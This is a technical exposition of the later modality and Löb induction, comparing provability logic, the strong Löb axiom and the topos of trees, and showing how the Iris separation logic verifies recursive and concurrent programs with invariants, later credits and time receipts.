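The main difference is that the later modality satisfies P → ▷P, while provability does not in general satisfy P → □P. The first principle expresses downward closure, meaning that what holds with n steps left also holds with fewer. The second would mean that every true sentence has a proof, so logicians call it the completeness principle.

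If PA proved the completeness principle P → □P for every P, it would prove its own inconsistency. Let C be ¬□⊥, which means that PA is consistent. Gödel's second theorem is provable in PA, so PA proves □C → □⊥. If PA also proved C → □C, it would prove that if PA is consistent, then PA is inconsistent. This implies □⊥ in classical logic, but □⊥ is false. PA does prove P → □P when P means that some search succeeds, because PA can repeat the successful search step by step. □P is a sentence of this kind, so PA proves □P → □□P.

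In programming terms, P → ▷P is the type of next, whereas a function of type P → □P would take a value and return source code for it. Such a function is easy to write for numbers, but a program that receives a function as an argument can run it and still be unable to recover its source code.

In an appendix to *Löb's Theorem*, Gross and colleagues write of their system for FairBot that "it should not validate" A → □A. They allow a proof of A with no remaining assumptions to become a proof of □A. If they allowed this for proofs that still depend on assumptions, one could assume A, infer □A, and discharge the assumption to get A → □A. Their box therefore records assumptions, so quoting a proof of A from some assumptions gives code for "A follows from these assumptions", not code for A alone.

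### The strong axiom as Löb's formula plus P → ▷P

The two rows where the columns differ amount to a single difference. In *Lewis and Brouwer meet Strong Löb*, Albert Visser and Tadeusz Litak show that the strong Löb axiom is equivalent to Löb's formula together with P → ▷P. The proof needs only intuitionistic logic, distribution, and the rule that if P is a theorem, so is ▷P.

Start with the strong Löb axiom. The derivation of P → ▷P goes back to Dick de Jongh.

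1. Assume P, and let Q be "P and ▷P".
2. Suppose ▷Q. Since Q implies P, distribution gives ▷P. Together with the assumption P, this gives Q.
3. So ▷Q → Q, and the strong Löb axiom gives Q. One half of Q is ▷P.

Putting ▷ in front of the theorem (▷P → P) → P and distributing it over the outer implication gives Löb's formula, ▷(▷P → P) → ▷P.

For the converse, start with Löb's formula and the principle that whatever holds now holds later.

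1. Assume ▷P → P.
2. This assumption holds now, so it also holds later: ▷(▷P → P).
3. Löb's formula gives ▷P.
4. By the assumption in line 1, P follows.

Arithmetic has no counterpart of line 2. A sentence we assume may have no proof, so we cannot put □ in front of it. This is why Löb's theorem requires a proof of □P → P, while the strong Löb axiom works even if ▷P → P depends on other assumptions. A user can therefore begin Löb induction in the middle of a proof and keep all current hypotheses, since they also hold later.

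Bergwerf starts from a weaker principle, the rule that if ▷P → P is a theorem, then so is P. With P → ▷P and distribution, this rule also implies the strong axiom. One way to show this is to apply the rule to the axiom itself. Let Q be (▷P → P) → P, and assume ▷Q and ▷P → P. The second assumption also holds later, so ▷Q gives ▷P, and P follows. So ▷Q → Q is a theorem, and the rule gives Q.

### Why the logic of later is intuitionistic

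If P is ⊥, the strong Löb axiom becomes (▷⊥ → ⊥) → ⊥, which amounts to

¬¬▷⊥.

Classical logic lets us cancel the double negation, which leaves ▷⊥. Because ⊥ implies every P, distribution then gives ▷P for every P. This makes the modality useless, because assuming ▷P in a Löb induction doesn't help prove P if ▷P is always true.

Intuitionistic logic does not allow the double negation in ¬¬▷⊥ to be cancelled. In the numerical version of the stage semantics, ▷⊥ has value 1, ¬▷⊥ has value 0, and ¬¬▷⊥ has value ∞. So ¬¬▷⊥ is valid, but ▷⊥ is not.

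Anyone who wants to keep classical logic must give up P → ▷P, as Appel and colleagues did in 2007. In 2015 Clouston and Goré credited that work with popularizing Nakano's modality, and noted that its Löb rule, which they said applied to certain "necessary" types, corresponds to the strong axiom. Clouston later reread the paper for his blog post *Discussing “A very modal model of a modern, major, general type system”* and concluded that it departs seriously from Nakano's ideas, since its semantics resembles that of a classical modal logic. After discussing it with his colleague Ian Shillito, he came to believe that the system is plain GL, though he says he has not proved this.

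His suggestion is plausible because, in a classical modal logic with distribution and □P → □□P, the Löb rule is enough to derive Löb's formula. To confirm it, one would also have to show that the 2007 semantics validates no laws beyond those of GL.

### Substitution and fixed points

The principle P → ▷P also makes it easier to replace one proposition by another. If P and Q are equivalent now, they are equivalent later, so we may replace P by Q even under ▷. Visser and Litak point out that substitution then works as it does in propositional logic without modalities. In arithmetic, we need a proof of the equivalence to do this under □. For example, the consistency sentence C and 0 = 0 are both true, and hence equivalent, but PA proves only 0 = 0.

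This has a striking effect on circular definitions. Suppose we want a proposition r that is equivalent to F(r), where every r in F stands under ▷. In the logic of later, the solution is F(⊤), which we get by replacing r with a true proposition once. The check is short:

- If F(⊤) holds, then F(⊤) is equivalent to ⊤, so we may substitute it for ⊤ and get F(F(⊤)).
- Suppose F(F(⊤)) holds, and assume ▷F(⊤). Then F(⊤) and ⊤ are equivalent later, which is enough for a substitution under ▷, so F(⊤) holds. This proves ▷F(⊤) → F(⊤), and the strong Löb axiom gives F(⊤).

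Substituting ⊤ for k in the delayed Curry sentence k = (▷k → X) gives the solution X, since ▷⊤ → X is equivalent to X. In GL, the solution for the arithmetical sentence L, which is equivalent to □L → X, is instead □X → X, the reflection principle for X. The strong Löb axiom makes ▷X → X equivalent to X, so the two forms of solution coincide for the later modality.

Visser and Litak also show that the uniqueness of such solutions, stated as an implication, is as strong as the strong Löb axiom. The equation r = (P or ▷r) has ⊤ as a solution. If ▷P → P holds, then P is also a solution, because "P or ▷P" is then equivalent to P. If the solution is unique, P is equivalent to ⊤, so P holds.

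### Removing the modality from a theorem

Despite these differences, the two modalities have the same restriction on elimination. If ▷P is a theorem of the logic of step-indexed propositions, so is P, and Bergwerf includes this among his rules. The number of ▷P is one more than the number of P, so if the number of ▷P is ∞, so is the number of P. PA has the corresponding rule for □.

Each rule can lead to a contradiction when we add certain axioms. The rule for □ would make PA contradictory if we added "PA is inconsistent". Similarly, if we added ▷⊥ to the logic of later, the rule for ▷ would let us infer ⊥. Without the rule, the enlarged logic is consistent, since all its theorems hold in a model whose only stage is stage 0.

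The implication ▷P → P is much stronger than the rule. If we add it for every P, the strong Löb axiom lets us prove every P, just as Löb's theorem does in a system that proves □P → P for every P. Later elimination is therefore no easier to add than reflection, although ▷ satisfies stronger axioms than □.

### Theories that prove their own completeness principle

The table compares ▷ with provability in classical arithmetic. If the usual derivability conditions hold, an arithmetical theory that proves P → □P for every P, where □ is its own provability predicate, also satisfies the strong Löb axiom. A classical theory can prove P → □P for every P only if it proves its own inconsistency. For example, PA with the axiom "PA is inconsistent" proves □P for every P, and therefore P → □P.

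Intuitionistic arithmetic offers a better example. Heyting arithmetic (HA) has the axioms of PA but lacks the law of excluded middle. In 1982 Visser introduced an extension called HA\*, whose axioms are those of HA plus A → □A for every sentence A, where □ means provability in HA\* itself. This description is circular, but HA proves that exactly one theory fits it.

We can also describe HA\* without the circularity, by translating sentences. The translation leaves equations, "and", "or" and "there is" unchanged. To each implication and each statement about all numbers, it adds the claim that HA proves the translated statement. Every translated sentence then implies its own provability. HA\* consists of the sentences whose translations HA proves. The translation of ⊥ is ⊥, so if HA is consistent, HA\* is too.

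HA\* satisfies the strong Löb axiom, so it proves ¬¬□⊥, which denies that HA\* is consistent. But it does not prove □⊥. Visser and Litak's argument for this uses the fact that HA\* is sound for a class of sentences that includes every □P. If HA\* proved □⊥, a proof of ⊥ would exist, and HA\* would be inconsistent. For the same reason, HA\* proves P whenever it proves □P. Provability in HA\* therefore agrees with the later modality in every row of the table and has the same elimination rule.

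The drawback is that HA\* proves its own inconsistency, which is false on the ordinary reading of its sentences. Visser and Litak concede that HA\* is "perhaps, not philosophically a convincing theory" and value it as a tool. For example, Visser used it to simplify Michael Beeson's 1975 proof that HA does not prove certain principles about the continuity of computable operations.

Intuitionistic strong Löb logic, or iSL, is the modal logic whose only principles are intuitionistic logic, distribution, the rule for boxing theorems and the strong Löb axiom. HA\* obeys all the laws of iSL and some others. *Lewis and Brouwer meet Strong Löb* gives an example, which Visser credits to Mojtaba Mojtahedi. If HA\* proves from □⊥ that ¬A implies "B or C", then it also proves from □⊥ that ¬A implies B or that ¬A implies C. HA\* can prove this connection itself, but iSL cannot.

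Visser and Jetze Zoethout found a theory whose provability logic is iSL. They first restrict HA to axioms with small code numbers, where a number counts as small if a certain very fast-growing function has a value for it. The function has a value for every number, so the restriction removes nothing, but HA cannot prove that. They apply the same kind of translation to this restricted version and then add all the axioms of HA again. The resulting theory proves that if P holds, then P has a proof in the restricted theory. Any such proof is also a proof in the full theory, which gives P → □P.

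□ in an arithmetical theory can obey exactly the laws of iSL. Even HA\* adds no laws to iSL for formulas without propositional letters. Every such formula is equivalent in iSL either to ⊤ or to ⊥ with some number of boxes in front. The conjunction of two boxed ⊥s is equivalent to the one with fewer boxes, and their disjunction to the one with more, as in the numerical stage semantics. For formulas with letters, however, the stage semantics has laws that iSL lacks.

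### The logic of the topos of trees

Two laws distinguish step-indexed propositions from iSL:

- (P → Q) or (Q → P)
- ▷P → (Q or (Q → P))

The first is Michael Dummett's linearity axiom, which holds because each proposition is a number or ∞, and any two of these are comparable. To check the second, suppose P has the number m. If Q's number is at most m, then Q → P is ∞. Otherwise Q's number is at least m + 1, which is the number of ▷P, so ▷P implies Q.

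Adding only the second law to iSL gives a logic called KM, after Alexander Kuznetsov and Alexei Muravitsky. Clouston and Goré show that the propositional logic of the topos of trees is KM with linearity, which they call KM_lin. Its models consist of points connected by a transitive "later" relation, which has no infinite paths and connects any two different points in one direction or the other. In the topos of trees, the points are the stages, and the relation leads from each stage to the smaller ones. The models of KM are the same, except that two different points need not be connected.

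In both logics, P → Q holds at a point if P implies Q there and P → Q holds at all later points. Clouston and Goré build their proof system by splitting implications this way. One result is that any invalid formula of length n fails in a model with at most n + 1 points.

KM's second law, which provability in HA\* does not obey, becomes ▷⊥ → (Q or ¬Q) when P is ⊥. In the stage semantics, ▷⊥ holds only at stage 0. No later stage can change whether Q holds, so excluded middle is valid there. But adding □⊥ to HA\* does not give us excluded middle. The models of iSL show how this is possible. They have one relation that leads to points where more propositions may hold, and another for the modality. Every modal step is also a step of the first kind, but not conversely. At a point with no modal steps left, ▷⊥ holds, but Q may still become true further on. In the topos of trees, by contrast, every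 move to a different stage is also a modal step.

Bergwerf replaces the two additional laws with a single comparison axiom:

(P → Q) or (▷Q → P).

In numbers, this means that either m ≤ n or n + 1 ≤ m. The second law follows because if ▷Q → P holds, then ▷Q gives P. Linearity follows because Q implies ▷Q. Bergwerf calls the axiom anti-intuitionistic because it makes some disjunctions provable when neither half is. He suspects that its scope is limited, and says it is unclear whether it still holds when quantifiers or propositions about mutable memory are added. For example, if two claims are about unrelated memory cells, neither need imply the other, however many steps remain. Iris propositions describe memory as well as steps, so a user of Iris can rely on the strong Löb axiom but not, in general, on any two propositions being comparable.

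## Löb induction in Iris: verifying a recursive program

Iris is a logic for proving concurrent programs correct. Its propositions are step-indexed, like those of the topos of trees, but they also describe memory that programs can change. To describe this memory, Iris builds on separation logic, which dates from around 2001.

### Ownership of memory

Suppose the memory cells at addresses p and q both contain 2, and a program writes 4 to the cell at p. The cell at q still contains 2 only if p and q are different addresses. Mansky uses this example in *CS 472*, a university course on program verification, to introduce the two special propositions of separation logic. The first, p ↦ 2, means that the cell at p contains 2, and it also expresses ownership, the exclusive right to read and write that cell. The second, the separating conjunction P ∗ Q, means that P and Q hold for separate parts of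 memory. If p ↦ 2 ∗ q ↦ 2 holds before the write, p and q must be different, and p ↦ 4 ∗ q ↦ 2 holds afterwards. An ordinary "and" would not justify this conclusion, because a single cell could satisfy both p ↦ 2 and q ↦ 2.

Ownership cannot be copied, so p ↦ 2 does not imply p ↦ 2 ∗ p ↦ 2. A proof that uses the cell at p consumes p ↦ 2 and produces a proposition describing the cell's new contents. A separating implication, P −∗ Q, lets us exchange resources that satisfy P for resources that satisfy Q.

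These rules let us verify a large program in parts. If we prove something about a piece of code using only the memory it touches, any separate memory stays unchanged. *Shaking Up the Foundations of Modern Separation Logic* (Spies, 2025) presents this "frame rule" as characteristic of the approach.

Iris is a library for Rocq. In a simplified version of its model, an Iris proposition is a set of pairs (n, a), where n is a stage and a is a resource, such as owned memory cells. If the set contains a pair, it also contains every pair obtained by lowering the stage or enlarging the resource. The later modality changes only the stage. P ⊢ Q means that, at every stage and for every valid resource, Q holds if P does.

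Spies proves the Löb rule here too, by induction on the stage. According to the Iris project's *The Iris 4.2 Reference* (2024), the rule also follows inside the logic from P ⊢ ▷P and guarded fixed points, as in Nakano's calculus.

### The weakest precondition

Users of Iris can choose the programming language of the programs they verify. The default is HeapLang, a small functional language with memory cells and threads. Iris represents a crash as a program that is stuck, meaning that it is not a finished value and cannot take a step, for example because it tries to add a number to a function.

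The weakest precondition wp e {Φ} means that e does not crash and that any value it returns satisfies Φ. Iris defines it in terms of the steps e can take. For a single-threaded program, the definition is roughly as follows.

- If e is a value, wp e {Φ} is Φ(e).
- If e is not a value, wp e {Φ} says that for every heap h, SI(h) −∗ (e can take a step in h, and for every step from e and h to some e′ and h′, ▷(SI(h′) ∗ wp e′ {Φ})).

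A heap is the complete contents of memory. SI(h), the state interpretation, connects the heap h with the ownership propositions, so that anyone who owns ℓ ↦ v knows that h really contains v at ℓ. A proof may assume SI(h) before a step and must re-establish SI(h′) after it. (This version leaves out the update modality, which lets a proof change its records of ownership to match a change in the heap.)

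The requirement that e can take a step rules out an immediate crash. The same weakest precondition must also hold after every possible next step, of which there may be several, so the program cannot crash later either. In a concurrent program, a step may also start new threads, and the definition requires, again under ▷, that none of them crash.

The definition of wp is recursive, but the inner wp occurs under ▷, so the definition is guarded and has a fixed point. This definition is a more elaborate version of the proposition eval from the topos of trees.

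The definition yields rules for each kind of program step. A pure step is one that does not depend on memory or change it, such as an addition or a function call. If e takes a pure step to e′, then

▷wp e′ {Φ} ⊢ wp e {Φ}.

To check this, assume ▷wp e′ {Φ} and SI(h). The program e can take a step, and its only possible step leads to e′ with the same heap, so we must prove ▷(SI(h) ∗ wp e′ {Φ}). We already have ▷wp e′ {Φ}, and SI(h) implies ▷SI(h). Since ▷ distributes over ∗, these two facts together prove the goal.

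The rule for writing w to a cell ℓ requires ownership of the cell:

ℓ ↦ v ∗ ▷(ℓ ↦ w −∗ Φ(())) ⊢ wp (ℓ := w) {Φ}.

Writing w to location ℓ in HeapLang returns the unit value (), since there is nothing useful to return. Ownership of ℓ ↦ v guarantees that the cell exists, so the write cannot get stuck, and the proof continues with ℓ ↦ w. Reading also relies on ownership of ℓ ↦ v but leaves the contents unchanged.

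Spies notes that a logic can verify recursive functions without step-indexing, by using coinduction instead. The definition of wp could also use a least or greatest fixed point instead of a guarded one. Iris needs ▷ mainly because its invariants, which describe memory shared between threads, may contain any Iris proposition. The definition of an Iris proposition therefore refers to itself, much like S = S → Bool, and has no solution without a delay.

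### Verifying a loop

The following function adds 2 to a memory cell, checks that the result is even, and calls itself:

loop ℓ = ℓ := !ℓ + 2; assert (even (!ℓ)); loop ℓ

Here !ℓ reads the cell. The assertion does nothing if its condition is true and gets stuck if it is false. We want to prove that the loop never gets stuck if the cell initially contains an even number. Call this statement S:

for every even number n, ℓ ↦ n −∗ wp (loop ℓ) {True}.

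The postcondition True puts no condition on the result. The table shows the proof, with "body" standing for the right-hand side of the definition of loop.

| Line | Assumptions | Still to prove | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ▷S | S | Löb induction |
| 2 | ▷S, n is even, ℓ ↦ n | wp (loop ℓ) {True} | take any even n and ownership of the cell |
| 3 | ▷S, n is even, ℓ ↦ n | ▷wp (body) {True} | the call is a pure step |
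| 4 | S, n is even, ℓ ↦ n | wp (body) {True} | remove one ▷ from the assumption and the goal |
| 5 | S, n is even, ℓ ↦ n + 2 | wp (assert (even (!ℓ)); loop ℓ) {True} | read the cell, add 2, write the sum |
| 6 | S, n is even, ℓ ↦ n + 2 | wp (loop ℓ) {True} | n + 2 is even, so the assertion succeeds |
| 7 | none needed | nothing | apply S to n + 2 |

Line 4 uses the rule that if P ⊢ Q, then ▷P ⊢ ▷Q. Two of the assumptions on line 3 have no ▷, but they hold now and therefore also later, so we may add one to each. The rule then removes a ▷ from every assumption and the goal. It never lets us replace ▷S with S while leaving the goal unchanged. We can use S on line 7 only because the program took a step on line 3.

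The programmer still has to verify the body. If the loop added 1 instead of 2, lines 1 to 4 would work unchanged, but the assertion on line 6 would have to succeed for an odd number. Löb induction lets the programmer assume the specification of the recursive call, but they must show that everything before that call is correct and that the call meets the specification's conditions.

The statement S must cover every even n. If we fixed n = 0 at the start, the assumption would apply only to a cell containing 0, but the cell contains 2 at the recursive call. S must also include ℓ ↦ n, because the first call uses up its ownership of ℓ ↦ n when it writes to the cell, and then passes ℓ ↦ n + 2 to the next call.

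Ownership also makes the proof valid in a concurrent program. Our loop owns the cell, so no other verified thread can write to it, for example by storing an odd number between the loop's write and the assertion. If several threads need the cell, they must share ownership through an invariant or a lock.

Verifying a function that calls itself twice takes one more idea. Spies's example is the usual recursive Fibonacci program, which computes fib(n − 1) + fib(n − 2). Löb induction gives us an assumption about fib, but applying it to one call uses it up, so we can't apply it to the other. We cannot copy a weakest precondition in general, because it may contain ownership of memory.

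The solution is to prove the specification of fib without relying on exclusive ownership. A proposition proved this way is called persistent, and we can use it as often as we like. (Iris writes its persistence modality as □, which is unrelated to provability.) The specification S can also be proved this way, since each use of it comes with its own ℓ ↦ n.

### The tactic script

Users of Iris rarely write such proofs out by hand. In Rocq they enter commands called tactics, each of which transforms the current goal. The Iris Proof Mode displays the Iris assumptions and the goal after every command, much as the table does. In outline, the proof about the loop looks like this:

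```
Lemma loop_safe (l : loc) (n : Z) :
  Z.Even n → l ↦ #n -∗ WP loop #l {{ _, True }}.
Proof.
  iIntros (Hn) "Hl".
  iLöb as "IH" forall (n Hn).
  wp_rec.
  wp_load. wp_store.
  (* show that the assertion succeeds *)
  iApply ("IH" with "[%] Hl").
  (* show that n + 2 is even *)
Qed.
```

The first tactic names two assumptions, Hn (n is even) and Hl (ownership of the cell). The tactic iLöb starts the Löb induction and adds the assumption IH, which is ▷S. The clause "forall (n Hn)" makes IH cover every even number, not just the current n. iLöb automatically includes the ownership Hl in the statement and makes IH persistent, so the same script would work for a function with two recursive calls.

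Next, wp_rec carries out the function call and removes the ▷ from IH (lines 3 and 4 of the table). The tactics wp_load and wp_store handle the read and the write. At the recursive call, iApply uses IH and passes it the cell. We then have to prove that n + 2 is even, which is ordinary arithmetic.

The user never mentions a stage or counts steps. Applying IH before wp_rec would fail, because IH would still have a ▷ in front and the goal would not.

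### Programs that never return

Now take a function that does nothing except call itself:

spin = spin

We can prove wp (spin) {False}, whose postcondition no value satisfies, just as we proved eval for a loop that steps to itself. Löb induction lets us assume ▷wp (spin) {False}, and after one pure step this is what remains to be proved. The conclusion is true because spin never gets stuck and never returns a value. Such specifications express partial correctness, which means they describe what holds if a program returns but don't guarantee that it returns. Partial correctness is a safety property, whereas termination is a liveness property.

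The proof gives us False only after spin returns, which never happens, so it does not establish False as a proposition of Iris. We can also verify a program that calls spin and then adds a number to a function. After the call we may assume False, which implies anything, including that the faulty addition is safe. This is harmless because the addition never runs.

Spies verifies a more useful program, a function that searches for a number with a given property. It tests n, returns n if the test succeeds, and otherwise calls itself on n + 1. Under the specification, any returned number has the property and no smaller number from n upwards does. The specification guarantees only partial correctness, so it leaves open whether the search ends. In the recursive case, Löb induction lets us assume the specification for the search from n + 1. Since the test has failed for n, the result is also correct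 for the search from n.

Suppose the property is "even, greater than 2, and not the sum of two primes". In Iris, we can then prove that any number the search returns refutes the Goldbach conjecture. The proof is short, but it does not show whether the conjecture is true. That depends on whether the search ends, which Löb induction does not establish.

A guarantee of this kind is still valuable for the many programs that can run forever for good reasons. *Building Blocks for Step-Indexed Program Logics* (Somers, Hinrichsen and colleagues, 2026) verifies a lock that a thread acquires by trying until it succeeds. When an attempt fails, the function calls itself, and Löb induction covers the recursive call. The proof shows that a thread that gets the lock may use the data the lock protects, but not that every waiting thread eventually gets the lock.

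### From Iris to Rocq: the adequacy theorem

So far we have proved statements inside Iris, and their meaning depends on stages and resources. The adequacy theorem turns them into statements about actual runs of a program. In the form that Spies gives for HeapLang, it says:

Suppose wp e {φ} is provable in Iris without assumptions, where φ is an ordinary Rocq property of values. Then, from any starting heap, e never gets stuck and every value it returns satisfies φ.

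The conclusion refers only to the definition of HeapLang's steps, not to Iris, ▷ or ownership, so a reader who trusts Rocq can understand and accept it without studying Iris's rules.

Our proof about the loop assumes ownership of a cell, so to apply the adequacy theorem we first need a complete program, such as one that creates a cell containing 0 and calls loop on it. Creating the cell gives us ℓ ↦ 0, and 0 is even, so S applies. The adequacy theorem then implies that the assertion doesn't fail in any run. For spin, the theorem implies that every returned value satisfies False, so no run returns a value.

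We prove the theorem for an arbitrary run of n steps that takes the program e and heap h to e′ and h′. If we again leave out the update modality, the argument goes as follows.

1. Set up SI(h) for the initial heap and unfold the definition of wp along the run. Each program step adds one ▷. After n steps, Iris proves ▷ⁿ(SI(h′) ∗ wp e′ {φ}), where ▷ⁿ stands for n copies of ▷.
2. Unfold wp once more. If e′ is a value, Iris proves ▷ⁿφ(e′). Otherwise it proves ▷ⁿ(e′ can take a step in h′).
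3. In both cases, Iris has proved an ordinary Rocq statement under n laters. By the soundness theorem for Iris's underlying logic, that statement is true in Rocq.

Line 3 uses the soundness theorem: if Iris proves ▷ⁿA, where A is an ordinary Rocq statement, then A is true. Iris represents A by a proposition that holds at every stage if A is true and at no stage if A is false. If Iris proves ▷ⁿA, then ▷ⁿA holds at every stage, including stage n. By the definition of ▷, A then holds at stage 0, so A is true. This argument works only for statements whose truth does not depend on the stage, so the postcondition φ must be an ordinary property.

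The whole argument takes place outside Iris, in the metatheory Rocq, where Iris propositions are sets and we can reason about which stages belong to them. Iris cannot prove ▷A → A for every ordinary statement A, because Löb induction would then prove False. The adequacy theorem instead derives a conclusion in the metatheory from a completed Iris proof.

The number n must also come from outside Iris. Unlike Gatsby, Iris proves acc, the proposition "there is an n such that ▷ⁿFalse". Löb induction lets us assume that this proposition holds later. We can move the ▷ past "there is an n", so ▷ⁿ⁺¹False holds for some n, and n + 1 is the number we need. But Iris does not prove ▷ⁿFalse for any particular n, since the soundness theorem would then make False true in Rocq. In the proof of adequacy, the run under consideration fixes n before we look at what Iris proves. This is enough for safety, because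 every crash happens after a finite number of steps.

The general version in the Iris project's reference covers programs with many threads and applies to any Rocq statement p about a finite run. To prove p, one verifies the initial threads in Iris and then derives p from what the logic guarantees about the final state. It follows that every thread, including those started during the run, either has finished or can take another step. It also follows that memory always stays within a given set of allowed states, if SI implies this. The project reports that Rocq has checked every result in the document.

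### Projects that use Iris

Researchers have adapted Iris to many languages and kinds of software. Spies's list of projects includes Perennial (2019), which verifies concurrent Go systems that must keep their data intact after a crash, and a 2020 proof that a type system for the core of Scala is sound. Cosmo (2020) supports reasoning about OCaml programs that run on several processor cores, and RefinedRust (2024) verifies Rust programs.

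The steps and state interpretation differ between projects, but the basic structure of wp stays the same. Somers and colleagues developed a common component for the part of wp's definition that deals with ▷. They built it into RefinedRust, Perennial, Actris (for programs that exchange messages) and Trillium (for comparing a program's runs with those of an abstract model). They checked the results in Rocq.

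Iris 4.4, described in the Iris project's *Release of Iris 4.4 and std++ 1.12, Announcement of iris-contrib*, works with Rocq 8.19 to 9.0 and lets resources use a more general kind of step-indexing. Iris 4.5 supports Rocq 9.0 to 9.2. According to the project's *Iris 4.5 and std++ 1.13 release*, it also extends two tactics that deal with ▷, iNext and wp_pure, to support later credits, which are another way to remove a later.

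## Removing the later modality and what it costs

In the proof about the loop, a program step removed the only ▷ that Löb induction had introduced. Proofs about shared memory often contain more laters than the program has steps, or a later that appears after the last step. Iris cannot allow ▷P → P in general, so its users need other ways to get from ▷P to P. They call this the later elimination problem.

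### Why an invariant yields only ▷P

An invariant, written inv(P) here, is the proposition that P holds at every moment from now on. A user creates one by giving up P. Because inv(P) is persistent, every thread can have a copy. Any thread can open the invariant during a single atomic step, which no other thread can interrupt. The thread then gets ▷P and must return it at the end of the step.

This ▷ arises because propositions and invariants in Iris refer to each other. Iris tracks invariants with an imaginary memory that maps each invariant's name to a proposition, and it avoids the circularity by delaying the propositions in that memory. Matsushita (2023), in *Non-Step-Indexed Separation Logic with Invariants and Rust-Style Borrows*, identifies this delay as the exact source of the ▷ that users meet when they open an invariant.

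Laters add up when invariants contain invariants. Suppose the cell r always contains the address of another shared cell, which always contains a boolean:

inv(there is an s with r ↦ s ∗ inv(s ↦ true or s ↦ false)).

Reading r gives us the address s, but the inner invariant is still under a ▷, and we can't open it until we remove that ▷. In a structure with k such levels, k laters separate the root from the innermost cell.

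### A paradox without the delay

Could Iris simply let us open inv(P) and get P? Matsushita and Tsukada (2025), in *Nola*, show that it could not, using a program that programmers call Landin's knot:

```
let r = ref (fun () -> ()) in
r := (fun () -> !r ());
!r ()
```

The first line creates a memory cell r containing a function that does nothing. The second replaces that function with one that calls whatever function r contains, and the third calls the function in r. That function calls itself forever through the cell, although no function in the program refers to itself by name.

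Let J be the proposition "r contains a function that terminates when called". If opening inv(J) gave us J without a ▷, we could prove that the program terminates.

1. At first, r contains the function that does nothing. This function terminates, so J holds and we can create inv(J).
2. Let g be the new function. When called, g reads r. We open inv(J) during this read and learn that the function in r terminates. This fact is persistent, so we can keep a copy of it after closing the invariant. Since g only calls that function, g terminates too.
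3. Writing g to r therefore preserves J, so the invariant allows the write.
4. The last line calls the function in r, which terminates for the same reason as in line 2.

With the actual rule, line 2 yields only ▷J, and the proof stops there.

This argument concerns a logic for proving termination, and Iris's usual wp doesn't prove termination. Krebbers and colleagues had already found a related paradox in 2017, which concerns updates to a proof's records of ownership and involves no running program. Matsushita and Tsukada also give a simpler version of that paradox that works without storing invariants inside invariants.

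### Three ways to remove a later

A lock lets threads share a resource for longer than one atomic step. If the invariant is that a cell contains an even number, a thread that adds 1 twice would break it after the first addition. With a lock, the thread can take the cell, make both additions, and then give it back. Somers and colleagues verify a spin lock, which consists of a memory cell lk that contains false when the lock is free and true when a thread holds it:

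acquire lk = if CAS lk false true then else acquire lk

release lk = lk := false

CAS, or compare-and-swap, is an atomic operation. Here it changes false to true if the cell contains false, and reports whether it did so. If P is the resource that the lock protects, we define

Lock lk P = inv(there is a b with lk ↦ b ∗ (if b is false, then P)).

The specification to prove is Lock lk P −∗ wp (acquire lk) {P}. The proof removes laters in three different ways.

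1. We start a Löb induction, which gives us the specification of the recursive call under a ▷.
2. We open the invariant during the CAS and get its contents under a ▷. The later modality distributes over "there is" and over ∗, so for some b we have ▷(lk ↦ b) and ▷(if b is false, then P).
3. The CAS needs lk ↦ b now. This proposition is timeless, which allows us to drop its ▷.
4. If b is false, the CAS writes true. The invariant no longer has to contain P, so we keep ▷P. P may not be timeless, but the program still has to evaluate the "if", and that program step removes the ▷.
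5. If b is true, the CAS changes nothing and acquire calls itself. A program step removes the ▷ from the assumption of line 1, which completes the proof.

A proposition is timeless if its truth does not depend on the stage. In practice, this covers propositions that contain no invariants, laters or weakest preconditions. For timeless P, the implication ▷P → P can fail only at stage 0, where ▷P holds even if P is false. Iris's full definition of weakest precondition (wp) requires nothing at stage 0, so we can drop the ▷ from a timeless assumption when proving a wp, but not when proving an arbitrary proposition.

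### Later credits

The third method fails if the later appears when the program has no steps left. Suppose someone has already verified the lock with a simpler specification that doesn't mention P. Under this specification, acquire returns a token, Locked lk, which nobody can copy, and release takes the token back. We want to derive the specification with P from the simpler one, without going through the code again. Somers and colleagues do this by adding a second layer, the invariant

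inv(Locked lk or P).

While the lock is free, this invariant contains P. While a thread holds the lock, the thread has P and the invariant contains the token Locked lk. To acquire the lock, we call acquire, which gives us the token, and then open the invariant. We have the only token, so the invariant must contain P, and we exchange the token for P. But opening the invariant gives us only ▷P, and acquire has already returned, so none of its steps remain at which we could remove the later.

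The call to acquire took at least one step, but its simpler specification doesn't include this fact. Later credits, a subject of Spies's dissertation, solve the problem. Each program step produces a credit, written £1, which we own in a proof as we would a memory cell. We can spend the credit to turn one ▷P into P at any point in the proof, not only at a program step. If the simpler specification has acquire return £1 along with Locked lk, we can spend the credit on ▷P after the exchange.

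Credits don't reintroduce the general implication ▷P → P, because a proof can use each credit only once. A run of n steps produces n credits. The adequacy proof fixes n in advance, so it still has only a finite number of laters to account for.

Pulse, a separation logic for the language F\*, relies on credits even more heavily. According to Somers and colleagues, most program steps in Pulse remove no laters. The user instead inserts a "buy" instruction, which the compiler erases, wherever the proof needs a credit.

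### Time receipts

One credit per step is sometimes too few. Somers and colleagues illustrate this with a queue, stored as a chain of cells with pointers to its head and tail. They define the chain predicate by guarded recursion: the first cell contains an element and a pointer, and ▷(the rest is a chain). In a queue of n elements, ownership of the tail cell is therefore under n laters.

Taking an element from the head unfolds the definition once, and a program step removes the resulting ▷. Adding an element to a queue of n elements writes directly to the tail cell, so the proof must remove n laters, but the operation takes only a small constant number of steps. Ownership of the tail cell is timeless, but that helps only with the last ▷, because a proposition that contains a later is not timeless. Saving up credits doesn't help for long either. Filling an empty queue with n elements means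 removing 0 + 1 + … + (n − 1) laters, which grows as n², while the number of steps grows linearly.

One could avoid the laters by defining this queue's predicate by ordinary recursion on the list of elements. Somers and colleagues chose guarded recursion to imitate the message channels of Actris. An Actris channel has a protocol that may refer to itself and need not get smaller as messages arrive, so ordinary recursion doesn't work there. The first way to remove the laters in Actris was to add a dummy instruction to the program for each ▷.

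Flexible step-indexing, which Matsushita and others introduced in 2022, lets later steps remove more laters than earlier ones, for example one at the first step, two at the second and three at the third. The total for a run of fixed length is still finite, so adequacy still holds. A proof then needs to know how many steps the program has already taken. Time receipts provide this information, and there are two kinds:

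- A persistent receipt for n certifies that at least n steps have happened. We can copy it, and any step lets us raise it by 1. But receipts for 3 and for 5 together certify only 5, since they may refer to the same steps.
- An additive receipt can't be copied, and receipts for 3 and for 5 combine into one for 8. Each step produces only a limited number of them, so the specification of an operation has to state that it hands them out.

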